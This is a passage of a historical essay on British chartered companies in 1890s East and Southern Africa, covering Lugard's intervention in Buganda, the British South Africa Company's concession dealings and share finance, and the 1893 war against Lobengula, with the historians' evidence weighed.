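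While still in exile on an island in the lake, Mwanga asked the company for help. According to the Ugandan newspaper Daily Monitor, he wrote in November 1889 to Frederick Jackson, who led one of the company's caravans. He offered a monopoly of Buganda's trade, 3,500 pounds of ivory to maintain Jackson's men, and acceptance of the company's flag. By the time Jackson reached Buganda, Mwanga had regained his capital, and he refused to sign.

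The victorious Christians had meanwhile split into a Catholic party, called the French, and a Protestant party, called the English. Daily Monitor's *Bibles turn into bullets in Buganda* describes their quarrel as mainly political, because chiefs were competing for the king's favour and the land he could give them. Mwanga sided with the Catholics.

Captain Frederick Lugard, a British army officer working for the company, arrived during this dispute in December 1890. He chose a hill called Kampala and built a fort on it, although visitors normally asked the king where they might camp. At an audience with Mwanga, he decided for himself when to get up and leave. In his account, reprinted in Daily Monitor's *Capt Lugard meets Kabaka Mwanga*, he called this "a final assertion that I was my own master".

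About a week after arriving, Lugard presented Mwanga with a treaty giving the company powers over revenue, trade and justice. According to Daily Monitor's *Lugard arrives armed and unannounced*, Mwanga signed it on 26 December because he feared war if he refused. Labouchere told the Commons that Lugard had obtained the treaty by "fraud and violence", and that in any case it ran for only two years.

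Lugard was too weak to enforce it. Captain W. H. Williams recruited more Sudanese soldiers in Egypt and brought them to him in 1891. Lugard then joined both Christian parties in a campaign that defeated the Muslims, and afterwards marched west to look for Emin Pasha's old troops. Stanley's expedition, which the company's founders had sponsored, had brought Emin out but left many of his men behind. Lugard found their commander, Selim Bey, with about a thousand soldiers, according to ministers in Hansard, and posted most of them in forts on the western frontier. With these men, the company had a far larger army than it could pay.

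### The battle of Mengo

Lugard returned to Kampala around New Year 1892, just after a crisis in the palace. *The New Christian Sin of “Sodomy”* (Médard, 2026) reconstructs it from missionaries' diaries and letters. Mwanga was a Catholic in name, but he smoked hemp, had male lovers among his pages and relied partly on chiefs who had not converted. On 26 December the leading Catholic chiefs tried to purge the palace by force. They burned houses and killed several people. Mwanga, who thought they meant to kill him too, offered to join the Protestants.

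The Catholic leader, Stanislas Mugwanya, then proposed that the two parties depose Mwanga and enthrone a young nephew who was growing up in a Catholic mission. The Protestants refused. Mwanga's half-sister Sarah Nakamanya, who held the powerful office of queen sister, finally reconciled him with the Catholics. On 13 January she married Gabriel Kintu, their most feared general, although custom forbade queen sisters to marry.

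Eleven days later the parties were at war. A Catholic had killed a Protestant, and Mwanga declined to punish the killer. Lugard demanded justice. According to an old Britannica account excerpted by YourDictionary, the Catholics told Lugard's envoy that they would sack Kampala if Lugard interfered. Lugard gave the Protestants guns from the company's store.

The battle took place on 24 January. Nile Post's *Kabaka Mwanga* (2019) places the Catholics on the hills of Rubaga and Mengo, the site of the palace, and the Protestants on Namirembe. The Catholics were the larger party and might have won, but Lugard supported the Protestants with two Maxims, early machine guns. Mwanga fled to the island of Bulingugwe. Williams attacked it a few days later, and many people drowned trying to escape in canoes.

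Mwanga crossed into German territory. In an 1894 letter, printed in Médard's *Neutralising King Mwanga’s Power*, Mwanga recalled that Lugard and the Protestants had written to him there, promising that he could choose his religion if he came back. When he returned, he found the Catholic chiefs and his servants gone. The Protestant chiefs, he wrote, were "coming down every day to me and forcing me to be a Protestant". Their leader, Apolo Kagwa, became chief minister and held most of the power.

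Lugard confined the Catholics to Buddu, a province in the south-west. The settlement, whose text the bookseller Blackwell's reproduces, barred armed Catholics from leaving the province without permission. They also had to state how many guns they were taking and fly the British flag. Lugard made a separate peace with the Muslims, whose leader, Mbogo, gave him a royal drum that Lugard took with him when he left for England in June.

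### Who was to blame?

News travelled so slowly that ministers still had no reliable report in May of a battle fought in January. The first detailed complaint came through Paris. Press' *The Uganda Question*, a telegraphed report in a New Zealand newspaper, describes how the French foreign minister asked Britain to investigate Lugard. The Catholic bishop in Uganda, Jean-Joseph Hirth, had reported that the Protestants were the aggressors, that Lugard had given them men and munitions, and that the mission was in ruins.

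Lugard maintained that he had done everything he could to avoid war and that the Catholics had been determined to fight. Some evidence supports him. Catholic chiefs had attacked the palace only a month earlier, and Médard finds that British officials and missionaries had responded coolly when Mwanga offered to change sides. A company plotting to install a Protestant king would have welcomed him. But Lugard was still on his way back during most of that crisis, so the episode is weak evidence of what he wanted in January.

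The Foreign Office gave the inquiry to Captain J. R. L. Macdonald, an army engineer who had been surveying a railway route to the lake. (He was not the Major Macdonald who had inspected Goldie's company.) His report criticised Lugard's conduct of the campaign, according to Bodleian Libraries' *The Macdonald Report, 1890-1895*, and Lugard wrote a long reply. A letter sent to the Foreign Office from Uganda in April 1893 praised the report as exhaustive and unprejudiced. But Lugard had gone home before Macdonald took evidence, so he could not question the witnesses. The government never published the report, but it later paid the French mission £10,000 in compensation.

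Both sides had been preparing to fight, so Hirth's story of simple Protestant aggression is hard to accept. Lugard may well have needed allies to hold his fort, but his claim to have been keeping the peace is even harder to accept, because he armed one side before the battle.

Ugandan writers have been harsher. New Vision's *Was Kabaka Mwanga a villain or hero?* complains that most histories dwell on Mwanga's killing of Christians and pass over atrocities that Lugard and Williams committed during and after the battle. It relies on the historian Samwiri Lwanga-Lunyiigo, who used Hirth's writings. Hirth was on the losing side, but he was one of the few people who could record what happened to the Catholics.

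### A year's stay paid for by missionaries

The company's directors had ordered a withdrawal from Uganda in the summer of 1891, before Lugard fought at Mengo, because they could not pay for the occupation. According to a letter at SOAS Library, the Church Missionary Society asked Mackinnon in September whether the company would guarantee to stay until the end of 1892 if the society found money for it. An appeal to missionary supporters and the company's friends raised £26,000. McDermott later complained that this was less than the extra year had cost.

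Mackinnon told Lugard that the society had subscribed much of the money for his forces. Lugard was supposed to hold the balance between Protestants and Catholics, yet Protestant donors were helping to pay his soldiers. Catholics could hardly be expected to regard him as neutral, though the funding does not show that he took orders from missionaries. Labouchere even quoted him as saying that the introduction of Christianity had not entered his mind.

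When the company gave notice that it would leave Uganda, Salisbury took no action and told the directors that the decision was a matter for them and the people of Uganda. In August 1892 he lost office to Gladstone, whose Liberals were badly divided over the question. Gladstone and most of his Cabinet wanted to give up Uganda, but Lord Rosebery, the foreign secretary, wanted to keep it.

Gladstone was in an awkward position. His government had sent General Charles Gordon to evacuate Khartoum in 1884, and Gordon had died there before help arrived. If the company left Uganda and the Ganda parties went back to war, British missionaries might be killed too. In September the Cabinet agreed to pay the company to stay for three more months, until the end of March 1893.

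Rosebery's supporters used the time to campaign. Lugard came home in October and toured the country making speeches. Missionary groups, anti-slavery groups and businessmen sent petitions. Lugard reports in *The Rise of Our East African Empire* that Britain's chambers of commerce unanimously supported keeping East Africa, because foreign tariffs were shutting British manufacturers out of other markets.

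Labouchere compared these speeches to an auctioneer's advertisement for an estate. He used the company's own dispatches to argue that Uganda had nothing to sell and so could not buy British goods. He said a railway would cost about £3 million to build and £300,000 a year in subsidy, but would carry only enough trade for half a dozen trains a year. He also admitted that the opponents of annexation had held no meetings of their own, because they trusted the government.

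### Portal's mission and the protectorate

Rosebery got the Cabinet to send Sir Gerald Portal, the consul-general at Zanzibar, to report on what Britain should do. Portal's inquiry was open in theory, but Rosebery privately told him that the British public would expect to keep its sphere of influence. The company helped to equip Portal, who left the coast on 1 January 1893 with seven officers, 400 porters and 200 soldiers, according to The Spectator. He reached Kampala on 17 March.

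Three days later, before the news could have reached London, Labouchere asked the Commons to cut £5,000 from the mission's funding. He pointed out that Portal could take over the company's forts and troops and leave someone behind to govern, so that Britain would have a protectorate before Parliament had discussed one. He said of earlier annexations, "Of course, Parliament was obliged to pay for it." Gladstone replied that Labouchere had not quoted a word of the instructions. The money had already been spent, as Labouchere acknowledged, and the House rejected the cut. Rosebery had said openly that month that Britain was "pegging out claims for the future".

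On 1 April Portal lowered the company's flag at Kampala and raised the Union Jack. He also persuaded the Catholic and Anglican bishops to accept a new division of land and offices that gave the Catholics more than Lugard had allowed them. He died of fever in January 1894, soon after his return to England. Gladstone resigned in March, and Rosebery succeeded him.

Sir Edward Grey, a junior Foreign Office minister, announced the protectorate that June. According to Hansard's *Class V*, he said that the policy came "solely" from the situation the government found in Uganda, not from any definite views about expanding or retreating in Africa. This understated how hard Rosebery had worked for the protectorate, but the company had certainly narrowed the government's choices. It had made treaties, armed one party and brought in hundreds of Sudanese soldiers who now had to be paid.

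According to Galbraith, ministers blamed the company's failure on Mackinnon's poor management, while the directors complained that the government had used the company for political purposes without supporting it properly. They particularly resented the delay over the railway, which they said Salisbury's government had promised. The directors had the better case on Uganda, since the main British interest there was the Nile, but they had taken the job knowing how little capital they had. Mackinnon died in 1893, and two years later the company sold its remaining rights on the coast.

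Mwanga was pleased at first. In his letter of July 1894, he told the new British commissioner, Henry Colvile, that his pages had fired their guns to celebrate the Queen's protection, because it meant an end to the fighting. He then asked to become a Catholic again. Colvile had already forbidden this and threatened to replace him with a Muslim prince. Colvile feared that many of Mwanga's subjects would follow their king, and that the provinces set aside for Catholics would then be too small to hold them.

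## How the British South Africa Company raised its money

William Mackinnon's East Africa company had to give up Uganda because it ran out of money. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company had no more trade to support it than Mackinnon's, and it spent its capital even faster. But it kept raising new money for years, mostly by selling investors the prospect of gold.

### Poor ground on the Rand

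In 1886 prospectors found gold on the Witwatersrand, or Rand, the ridge in the Transvaal where Johannesburg now stands. Rhodes, who had made his fortune in diamonds at Kimberley, distrusted the new goldfield, hesitated, and then bought badly. Phimister's *Rhodes, Rhodesia and the Rand* lists what Rhodes and his partner Charles Rudd acquired. Their main mine held low-grade ore, the farm next to it lay on a break in the reef, and three farms farther west had no trace of the reef. Their company, Gold Fields of South Africa, started in 1887 with £250,000 in capital. It spent more than £100,000 on this ground and put the rest into diamond shares.

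In August 1888, after a stormy shareholders' meeting, Rudd wrote that he and Rhodes thought a concession covering all of Lobengula's kingdom was "our best chance of a big thing". Phimister concludes that Rhodes went north to recover his losses on the Rand and used British imperialism to help his private fortune.

The letter is better evidence about Rudd than about Rhodes. According to Galbraith, Rudd had no interest in enlarging the empire, whereas Rhodes wanted power and fame as well as money. Rhodes had also sent an earlier agent to Lobengula at the end of 1887, months before the letter. But he had bought the poor ground by then, and Gold Fields paid for Rudd's journey, so Phimister's explanation fits the order of events.

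### What Lobengula signed

Rudd reached Bulawayo, Lobengula's capital, in September 1888 with two companions, Francis Thompson and Rochfort Maguire. On 30 October the king gave the three men exclusive charge of all the metals and minerals in his dominions, apart from one existing concession. They could do whatever they thought necessary to extract them, and could keep other prospectors out. In return they promised £100 a month, 1,000 rifles, 100,000 cartridges, and either an armed steamboat on the Zambezi or another £500. (Rhodes suggested the steamboat, with Stanley's boat on the Congo in mind.)

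Charles Helm, the missionary who interpreted, later said that Rudd's party had made Lobengula promises that the written document left out. They had told him they would bring in no more than ten white men, obey his laws and "be his people". Galbraith thinks these assurances, rather than a false translation, explain why the king insisted that Rudd's party had tricked him. Lobengula also had a reason to want one strong company in his country, since it might keep out the many other fortune hunters who were angering his young warriors.

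Rival concession hunters soon told Lobengula that he had sold his country. He sent two envoys to Queen Victoria, escorted by Edward Maund, the agent of a London syndicate that wanted the gold for itself. Lord Knutsford, the colonial secretary, replied on her behalf in March 1889 that a king gives a stranger "an ox, not his whole herd of cattle". In April Lobengula wrote that Rudd had defrauded him. Another of his letters, dated 10 August, did not leave Cape Town until 25 October, four days before the Queen granted Rhodes's company its charter. In November Knutsford told Lobengula that the Queen approved of the concession.

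By then Maund's employers had become Rhodes's partners. Lord Gifford and George Cawston, who ran the London syndicate through their Exploring Company, had the City connections to block a charter for Rhodes but needed his concession. In December 1888 Knutsford had advised them that they would have a better chance of a charter if they joined forces with Rhodes. Maund then went back to Bulawayo and advised Lobengula, who still thought he was an independent friend, that the concession was legal.

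### Who owned the concession

In May 1889 the founders sold their concession to the Central Search Association rather than giving it to the company that received the charter. The Association was a new company with a nominal capital of £120,000, and the founders were its directors. It paid them in vendor shares, which a company issues in exchange for an asset rather than for cash. Gold Fields received 25,500 of these £1 shares and the Exploring Company 22,500. Rhodes, Rudd and the financier Alfred Beit took 36,000 between them. Baron Nathan Rothschild and Maguire had 3,000 each.

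The last 2,400 shares went to the Austral Africa Company, which claimed that Lobengula had verbally promised it a concession. One of its founders had gone home vowing to expose Rudd's agreement, but he became a supporter because of the shares. Sir Hercules Robinson, the high commissioner in South Africa, had backed Rudd's mission and allowed the rifles through. He received 250 shares after leaving office. Galbraith found no direct evidence that Robinson had expected a reward.

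In 1890 the founders replaced Central Search with the United Concessions Company, which held the same concession. They set the new company's nominal capital at £4,000,000, about 33 times that of Central Search.

The British South Africa Company leased the concession from another company that its founders controlled, in exchange for half the profits. The founders had let ministers believe that the British South Africa Company owned the concession, and the public did not know otherwise. People who bought shares in the British South Africa Company were therefore paying for the police, telegraph and government of a country, while half the profits would go to the founders' other company.

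The government later pressed the chartered company to buy the concession outright. The company did so at the end of 1893, after conquering Lobengula's kingdom, and paid with a million new shares, which doubled its share capital. Rhodes and his associates had interests in both the buyer and the seller.

| Date | Owner of the mining concession | What the concession cost or was worth |
|---|---|---|
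| October 1888 | Rudd, Thompson and Maguire | £100 a month, 1,000 rifles with ammunition, and a steamboat or £500 |
| May 1889 | Central Search Association | £92,400 in its own shares |
| 1890 | United Concessions Company | £4,000,000 nominal; £1–2 million at the share prices of 1892–93 |
| End of 1893 | British South Africa Company | 1,000,000 new shares, then worth just over £1 million |

When the market peaked in 1895, those million shares were worth more than £8 million on paper. The sellers had also offered to raise a loan of £170,000 for the chartered company if the deal went through before the end of 1893. After the war, the company was able to borrow £750,000.

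### Land from a supposed enemy

The Rudd Concession did not include land. The British government held that the company could not give settlers valid titles to farms until Lobengula granted it the right to do so, and he regarded its directors as thieves. The settlers were in Mashonaland, the country of the Shona people to the north-east. The company briefly considered arguing that Lobengula had no authority there, but its claim to Mashonaland's gold depended on his authority.

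Edouard Lippert, a financier from Hamburg and a cousin of Beit, offered a way out. In April 1891 his agent announced that Lobengula had given Lippert the sole right to grant land, open banks, coin money and conduct trade in the chartered company's territory. Lippert was to pay £1,000 and then £500 a year. The document's validity was doubtful because the only witnesses were one of the king's councillors and the agent's colleagues. Lobengula had agreed to a grant of this kind because he thought Lippert was the company's enemy.

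Lippert had been trying for years to make the company buy him out. Rhodes had once offered him 100 gold claims "for the sake of peace", and he angrily refused. This time, according to Galbraith's 1970 article, he received 30,000 shares in the company, 75 square miles in Matabeleland (the Ndebele country) and 50 in Mashonaland. Lobengula had tried to set one group of Europeans against another, but the company ended up with the land rights he had refused to give it.

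Once the company had land, it used the land in place of cash. It promised Sir John Willoughby, a British officer turned speculator, 600,000 acres of Mashonaland if he raised £50,000 to develop them. Officials were reluctant to enforce such conditions because confiscating land would have frightened other investors. Rhodes later found it almost incredible that nearly 500,000 Africans in the two provinces were cultivating 600,000 acres between them, the same area the company had promised Willoughby.

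### Half of every flotation

The chartered company always meant to leave gold mining to others, although the Colonial Office had assumed that the company would do the mining itself. Its rules let anyone with a cheap licence peg ten claims on a reef. To develop the claims further, the holder had to float a company by selling shares in the mine to the public, and the chartered company demanded half the vendor shares. Rhodes told the Duke of Abercorn, the chartered company's chairman, that they would get "half the minerals of the country".

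Suppose a promoter floated a mine with 100,000 £1 shares, sold 40,000 for cash and kept 60,000 as payment for the claims. The chartered company would take 30,000 of the promoter's 60,000 shares without spending anything. If excitement on the stock exchange then pushed the price to £2, the company's shares would be worth £60,000 before anyone had crushed any ore. To earn the same amount from dividends, it would have to wait for a working mine, but the ore might be poor, and wagons had to haul the machinery more than 800 miles from the railway at Kimberley.

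The promoter kept the other 30,000 vendor shares, so he had just as much reason to prefer a rising share price to a working mine. To keep his claims, he needed a certificate that a certain amount of work had been done on them, but did not have to show that they contained payable gold. The company could hardly have checked, since in 1893 it had fewer than twenty administrators for about 110,000 square miles.

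In 1892 the entire territory produced 779 ounces of gold, worth about £3,300 at the fixed price. The Rand produced 1,210,868 ounces that year, according to Graham's *The Randlord's Bubble 1894-6* (1996). By the end of March 1893, the chartered company had received shares with a nominal value of £116,270 from six flotations. Phimister calls this a meagre return. It was small compared with the company's spending, and the shares might have sold for much less than their nominal value. Even so, their nominal value was about 35 times the value of the gold produced in 1892.

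Miners resented handing over half their vendor shares, and the rule discouraged the serious ones. In May 1892 the company gave up its prior right to float mines and began to insist that claim holders open up the reef.

### Staying solvent

By July 1891 Rhodes had spent £700,000 in less than a year, and the company had £280,000 left. Six months later it had £12,000 in its London bank accounts. It could call for another £205,000 from holders of partly paid shares, but this was not enough to pay its bills.

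The share price had also been falling, from a little above £2 at the start of 1891 to 12s 6d by February 1892. Lord Randolph Churchill, a prominent Conservative politician and a shareholder, caused much of the fall. Two exploring syndicates had paid for him to tour Mashonaland, expecting useful publicity. He wrote in the Daily Graphic that he had seen no place fit for a prosperous European settlement, and his mining engineer found no deposits that would interest a large company.

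Rhodes kept the company running with money from his other businesses. De Beers, the diamond company he controlled, lent £3,500 a month, and Gold Fields, Beit and Rhodes put in £500 each. Other shareholders in these firms were unhappy, and the Gold Fields board agreed only when Rhodes threatened to resign. In return for their money, De Beers got the exclusive right to any diamonds in the chartered territory, and Gold Fields could peg 850 claims in Matabeleland without having to spend anything on them.

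The company had also used cheap shares to win political support. Rhodes had 34,000 to distribute among influential people in the Cape Colony at face value, which was often much lower than the market price. Galbraith estimates that well over 100,000 went to useful outsiders on these terms. Leopold II and one of his advisers took 5,000 between them, under other people's names. The company also paid journalists for favourable articles. One of them, John Verschoyle of the Fortnightly Review, threatened to expose the company unless he got £4,000, though he later withdrew the threat.

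In July 1891 a group of London financiers offered to "work the Press" and force up the company's share price for a fee of £5,000. Most of the directors liked the idea at first. Albert Grey, whom the government had wanted on the board to represent the public interest, refused to help rig the market, and the plan collapsed.

### The boom of 1895

The conquest of Matabeleland in 1893 gave promoters a new country to advertise. By March 1894 investors had put more than half a million pounds in cash into new mining ventures. A year later some two hundred companies were operating in the territory, and chartered shares reached £8 17s 6d on the Bulawayo stock exchange. By 1896 the nominal capital of all these businesses came to nearly £20 million.

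Rhodes already knew that the gold was disappointing. He had asked John Hays Hammond, the mining engineer of Gold Fields, to inspect the country, and Hammond's report of November 1894 made clear that there was no second Rand. Rhodes allowed the company to publish the report, but his description of it to the shareholders in January 1895 had them cheering the prospect of hundreds of miles of gold-bearing veins.

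Phimister argues that the boom owed more to events in the Transvaal than to faith in Rhodesian gold. Engineers had proved that the Rand's reefs continued deep underground, money was cheap in Europe, and many British investors could not tell a Rand mine from a Rhodesian one. Experienced settlers were more cautious. One wrote in 1894 that people were moving to Matabeleland mainly because there was nothing to do in Mashonaland.

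Rand shares were themselves overpriced. Graham compared what investors paid for them between 1894 and 1896 with the dividends the mines later paid over some twenty years. Even when he gave generous weight to distant dividends, shares in most of the companies had cost too much. He suspects that mine owners spread misleading news to sell their vendor shares at high prices, but says that proving it would take more research.

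Graham did not study Rhodesia, but Rhodes, Rudd and Beit were active in both markets, and promoters in both relied on vendor shares. If investors overpaid for mines that produced more than two million ounces a year, they had even less reason to pay £8 for a share in the chartered company. Prices began to fall after September 1895, three months before the Jameson Raid.

### Three decades without a dividend

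In August 1891 the radical MP Henry Labouchere wrote in his weekly paper, Truth, that the government had given the company's charter to "a gang of speculators and Company promoters" who meant to sell for fifty shillings what had cost them five or less. Two years later his paper called the company a stock-exchange swindle.

He was right about how the founders made their money, and their silence about who owned the Rudd Concession is hard to defend. But Rhodes kept putting his own money into the company when it was close to bankruptcy, whereas swindlers would normally have sold out and left. He may have done so partly to protect the value of his remaining shares.

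The company's defenders said dividends had never been the main aim. F. Verschoyle, who published an edition of Rhodes's speeches in 1900 and may have been the journalist the company once paid, claimed that shareholders were willing to wait for their profits until the company had done its duty to the empire. Chitofiri (2021), in *When should we expect a reasonable return on our investment Mr Rhodes?*, tested this claim against the records of the annual meetings. The prospectus had warned investors to expect nothing for two years, yet a holder of 1,500 shares asked about dividends at the first meeting, in December 1891, and the other shareholders applauded him. Rhodes promised them regular dividends at a "comparatively early date".

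Chitofiri's argument that the directors wanted only a business, and that the Colonial Office burdened them with governing a country, is less convincing. In July 1888, before he had any concession, Rhodes was already asking Robinson to support a chartered company with powers like those of George Goldie's company. The company also needed control of the territory to hand out farms and claim half of every mine. The minutes may also exaggerate the shareholders' discontent, because people who had sold at a profit in 1895 had no reason to attend the meetings.

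The company made no profit between 1890 and 1923, when it gave up governing Southern Rhodesia. In 1904 a shareholder named Humphreys complained that the capital had lost half its value since the last meeting and that only share dealers had made money. He visited Rhodesia in 1910 and came back full of praise for its prospects, a change that Chitofiri finds suspicious. At that year's meeting another shareholder, Dudgeon, said that the directors, who drew fees, seemed "content to pass on the thought of dividends to their grandchildren". When he complained in 1912 that the board would not listen to its critics, a director moved to stop him from speaking again. In 1917 another shareholder, Hedges, said he had thought of selling, but his shares were worth only about half what he had paid for them.

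## The occupation of Mashonaland and the war of 1893

The British South Africa Company spent £90,000 on the Pioneer Column, which occupied Mashonaland in 1890. Frank Johnson, a young adventurer, recruited about 200 pioneers under a contract with Rhodes, and several hundred company police went with them. The company promised each pioneer 15 gold claims and a 3,000-acre farm instead of wages, which would have cost it far more. The column set out in July, kept east of the Ndebele heartland, and in September reached the site of Fort Salisbury, now Harare.

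Most of the men planned to look for gold rather than farm. Galbraith writes that they expected to dig it from the surface with a pick and shovel. When they found that the reefs needed machinery, most sold their rights for about £100 each to speculators, including Johnson. Even by the company's estimate, settlers occupied only about 300 farms by the end of 1892.

Lobengula let the column pass because he thought attacking it would mean war with Britain. Sir Henry Loch, the new high commissioner in South Africa, and the Colonial Office both sent him messages assuring him that the column came in peace. The company presented the commander of its police as the "Queen's Induna", using the Ndebele word for a commander or royal councillor. John Moffat, the British resident at Bulawayo, privately warned Rhodes that sending so many armed men was a needless provocation. But the company paid Moffat's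 salary, and he had let its agent edit a message from the Queen to Lobengula.

Lobengula was largely right about the danger. Ministers later assumed that they would have to send troops if the settlers were losing a war.

### Government by settlers

By the end of 1890 the company had 650 police, who cost about £300 a year each, or £195,000 in all. The directors in London insisted on savings, so Rhodes reduced the force to 100 men by the end of 1891 and to 40 a year later. He relied instead on some 500 volunteers and on a rule that any able-bodied white man could be called out to fight.

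Farmers and prospectors were in charge of most of Mashonaland. Some became field cornets, local officers with the powers of magistrates. Others punished Africans without any authority, or forced them to work. One English miner wrote home that the only way to get labourers was to "go and catch them at dawn". Leander Starr Jameson, a doctor and close friend of Rhodes who became the company's administrator in 1891, almost always supported the settlers.

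In 1892 Jameson sent Captain Charles Lendy to deal with Ngomo, a Shona headman whose people had quarrelled with a trader over goods he said they had stolen. Lendy surrounded the village with Maxims and a small cannon. His men killed Ngomo and twenty others, took 47 cattle and suffered no losses. Lord Knutsford, the colonial secretary, privately told the directors that this was an "outrageous act" and that they could lose their charter if the public heard of it. Jameson replied, through Rhodes, that whites in Mashonaland could survive only by being firm, and he kept Lendy in his post.

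The company's growing control over the Shona also brought it into conflict with Lobengula. He had accepted a line between Mashonaland and his own country, but only as a limit on gold prospecting. He still expected tribute from Shona chiefs beyond it, and sent soldiers when they did not pay. Jameson at first recognised this right, but by 1892 he wanted the Shona to pay a hut tax to the company instead, which would raise revenue and push young men into paid work. He was collecting it by the spring of 1893, more than a year before the British government approved it.

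### The clash at Fort Victoria

In June 1893 Lobengula sent an impi, or Ndebele war party, to punish a chief near Fort Victoria, now Masvingo, whose people had stolen some of his cattle. The men killed a number of Shona but left the whites alone, as Lobengula had ordered, and Jameson telegraphed Rhodes that there was no cause for anxiety. Rhodes told him to make clear to Lobengula that no impi could cross the line again, because the raids frightened labourers away from the mines and farms.

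Jameson reached the district on 17 July and found the settlers furious. At a mass meeting two days earlier, they had vowed that if he did nothing, they would fight the Ndebele themselves, with 500 Boers from the Transvaal. Later that day he wired Rhodes that the company had to drive the impi out, and the reply was "if you do strike, strike hard".

The next day Jameson met the indunas outside the fort and gave them one hour to leave. Less than two hours later he sent Lendy after them with orders to shoot if they resisted. Lendy overtook a party already on its way home and opened fire, although it did not resist. His men killed about thirty, and one trooper said the ride had been "as good as partridge shooting".

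Jameson reported to Loch that the Ndebele had been burning a village and had fired first. An official inquiry later cleared Jameson of wrongdoing, and the government made him a Companion of the Bath.

### Farms in a country not yet conquered

Rhodes offered up to £50,000 of his own money for a war. He told the directors that peace would cost more, because guarding the border would take 700 to 800 men and cost £120,000 a year.

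He also saved money by paying the soldiers with Ndebele property. On 14 August Jameson signed an agreement with Allan Wilson, who represented the volunteers at Fort Victoria. Each man would receive a farm of more than 6,000 acres in Matabeleland, 15 claims on gold reefs and five on river gravel. The company would take half of any loot, chiefly cattle, and the officers and men would share the other half equally. Farms of this size for the 672 white men who eventually marched from Mashonaland would have covered more than four million acres.

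Lord Ripon, now colonial secretary, had forbidden the company to make any aggressive move without Loch's permission unless the Ndebele attacked first. But in 1892 the government had moved Moffat away from Bulawayo to save money, and afterwards it got much of its news from Johannes Colenbrander, who worked for the company. Colenbrander told Lobengula that white troops were coming and whites near the border that impis were coming.

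Jameson also had telegraph clerks hold back messages that might reveal his plans. They returned one to a clergyman because he mentioned in it that he had agreed to be the expedition's chaplain.

Lobengula was still trying to avoid a war. He sent envoys to the Queen in September, but Loch stopped them at Cape Town and sent them home with a demand that the raids cease. Early in October Jameson reported that Ndebele had fired on two policemen and that an impi of 7,000 was on the move. Galbraith agrees with Moffat that the impi was imaginary. Loch gave Jameson discretion to force the Ndebele back, and the columns started for Bulawayo. Rhodes, who was travelling up from the coast, waited where no telegram could reach him until it was too late to recall the columns.

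"Every day I hear from you reports which are nothing but lies," Lobengula wrote to Loch on 12 October.

### Maxims at the Shangani and Bembesi

Columns from Salisbury and Fort Victoria met on 16 October under Major Patrick Forbes. Zimbabwe Field Guide's *The Battle of Shangani* puts their combined strength at 672 white men and about 1,055 Shona, including women whom the columns had freed from the Ndebele. The columns had 414 horses, five Maxims and several other guns. At night they drew their 36 wagons into a laager, a defensive enclosure with the guns facing outwards.

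Forbes's column crossed the Shangani River on 24 October. The Ndebele had hoped to catch it earlier, in the Somabhula Forest, but missed it and followed its tracks. They surrounded the camp after dark and planned to attack at about ten o'clock, but Forbes sent up signal rockets to contact another column. The Ndebele had never seen rockets, and they put off the attack until dawn.

Shortly before four in the morning, some Shona went to fetch water and walked into the waiting Ndebele soldiers. The Ndebele then rushed the Shona camp, about 600 yards from the wagons, and the men in the laager fired into the dark at the flashes of the Ndebele guns. At first light, 200 or 300 men of the Insukamini regiment walked down a slope so calmly that Forbes took them for his own allies. They sat down and began shooting, and fire from the Maxims and about 200 rifles drove them back. The fighting was over by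 half past eight.

A wounded prisoner told Forbes that at least 5,000 men had taken part in the attack. The company's side lost one white man and many more Shona. A sergeant-major estimated that the Ndebele had killed 50 or 60 of the Shona. The company's guns killed other Shona who were running for the wagons. One trooper counted seven or eight of these deaths, while a scout, Jack Carruthers, put the number at about 40.

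The decisive battle came on 1 November near the Bembesi River. About 6,000 Ndebele surprised the columns, and roughly 1,000 of them had Martini-Henry rifles, according to Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Battle of Bembesi*. Rhodes's agents had supplied such rifles in payment for the Rudd Concession. The Ndebele again attacked across open ground, and the Maxim guns cut them down. Estimates of their losses vary widely.

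Lobengula had already left Bulawayo, and his people burned it before the company's men marched in on 4 November. Forbes then pursued him northwards, and on 3 December sent Allan Wilson across the Shangani with a small patrol to find him. The Press Association's *The Matabele War*, a cable of January 1894, reported that Wilson had reached Lobengula's wagon when the Ndebele returned and attacked. The river rose behind the patrol, help could not get through, and the Ndebele killed Wilson and the 33 men still with him.

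The British public made heroes of the dead men, but the pursuit had been badly led. Forbes had never fought an African army before this campaign, and Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Forbes’ retreat down the Shangani river in December 1893* describes mistrust between him, Wilson and a third commander, Pieter Raaff. Lobengula died a fugitive early in 1894, of smallpox according to some accounts and poison according to others.

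Imperial troops had also fought in the war. Colonel Hamilton Goold-Adams led the Bechuanaland Border Police, a British government force, towards Bulawayo from the south, along with Raaff's company volunteers and Tswana soldiers under King Khama. They kept some of Lobengula's regiments away from the main columns, and Phimister calls the imperial troops a valuable back-up. In November 1894 a reviewer in The Spectator complained that a new history of the war gave the imperial troops four or five pages out of more than three hundred, although they deserved to "divide the honour" of the victory. The reviewer suspected that the company's financial interests partly explained this. Forbes's account of the Shangani battle comes from that book.

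### Who wanted the war?

Phimister argues that from the end of July the company manufactured a war to rescue its finances. It already depended on loans, and its share price fell at any hint of trouble with the Ndebele, so an unsettled border might have ruined it. Conquest would remove the uncertainty and open goldfields that were supposed to be rich. Jameson telegraphed Rutherfoord Harris, the company's secretary in Cape Town, that they now had an "excuse for a row over murdered women and children" and that "getting Matabeleland open would give us a tremendous lift in shares".

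Galbraith's text dates this telegram to 19 July, the day after Lendy's attack, but his footnote gives 17 July. If the footnote is right, Jameson was thinking about the share price before anyone had fired a shot; otherwise, he may have seen the opportunity only after the attack.

Rhodes and Jameson certainly expected to destroy Ndebele power at some point, but Galbraith denies that they had planned the war for that summer. Early in 1892 Harris had written that such a war was at least two years off. Rhodes and Jameson wanted to choose the moment, and Albert Grey, one of the directors, told Rhodes in late July that he would have preferred another year of peace because so little of the company's money was available. In Galbraith's view, the need for a steady supply of Shona labour did more to bring on the war than hopes of gold in Matabeleland, and pressure from the settlers decided its timing.

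Jameson's assurances to Loch are poor evidence that he did not intend the first clash to start a war. In a telegram printed in Ian Colvin's biography, *The Life of Jameson*, he told Loch that he was sending a mounted party to get rid of the impi and expected "only a local matter". But on 24 July he told an associate that in his cables he used "the truth occasionally".

Settler anger and Lendy's brutality explain the July shooting well enough, but not the next ten weeks, when Lobengula asked for peace while the company hired soldiers, censored telegrams and invented an enemy army. Phimister's explanation is more convincing for this period, especially since Rhodes had worked out that a quick war would be cheaper than guarding the border. The shortage of money had also given the settlers their influence, because the company had dismissed most of its police and could not fight without the settlers.

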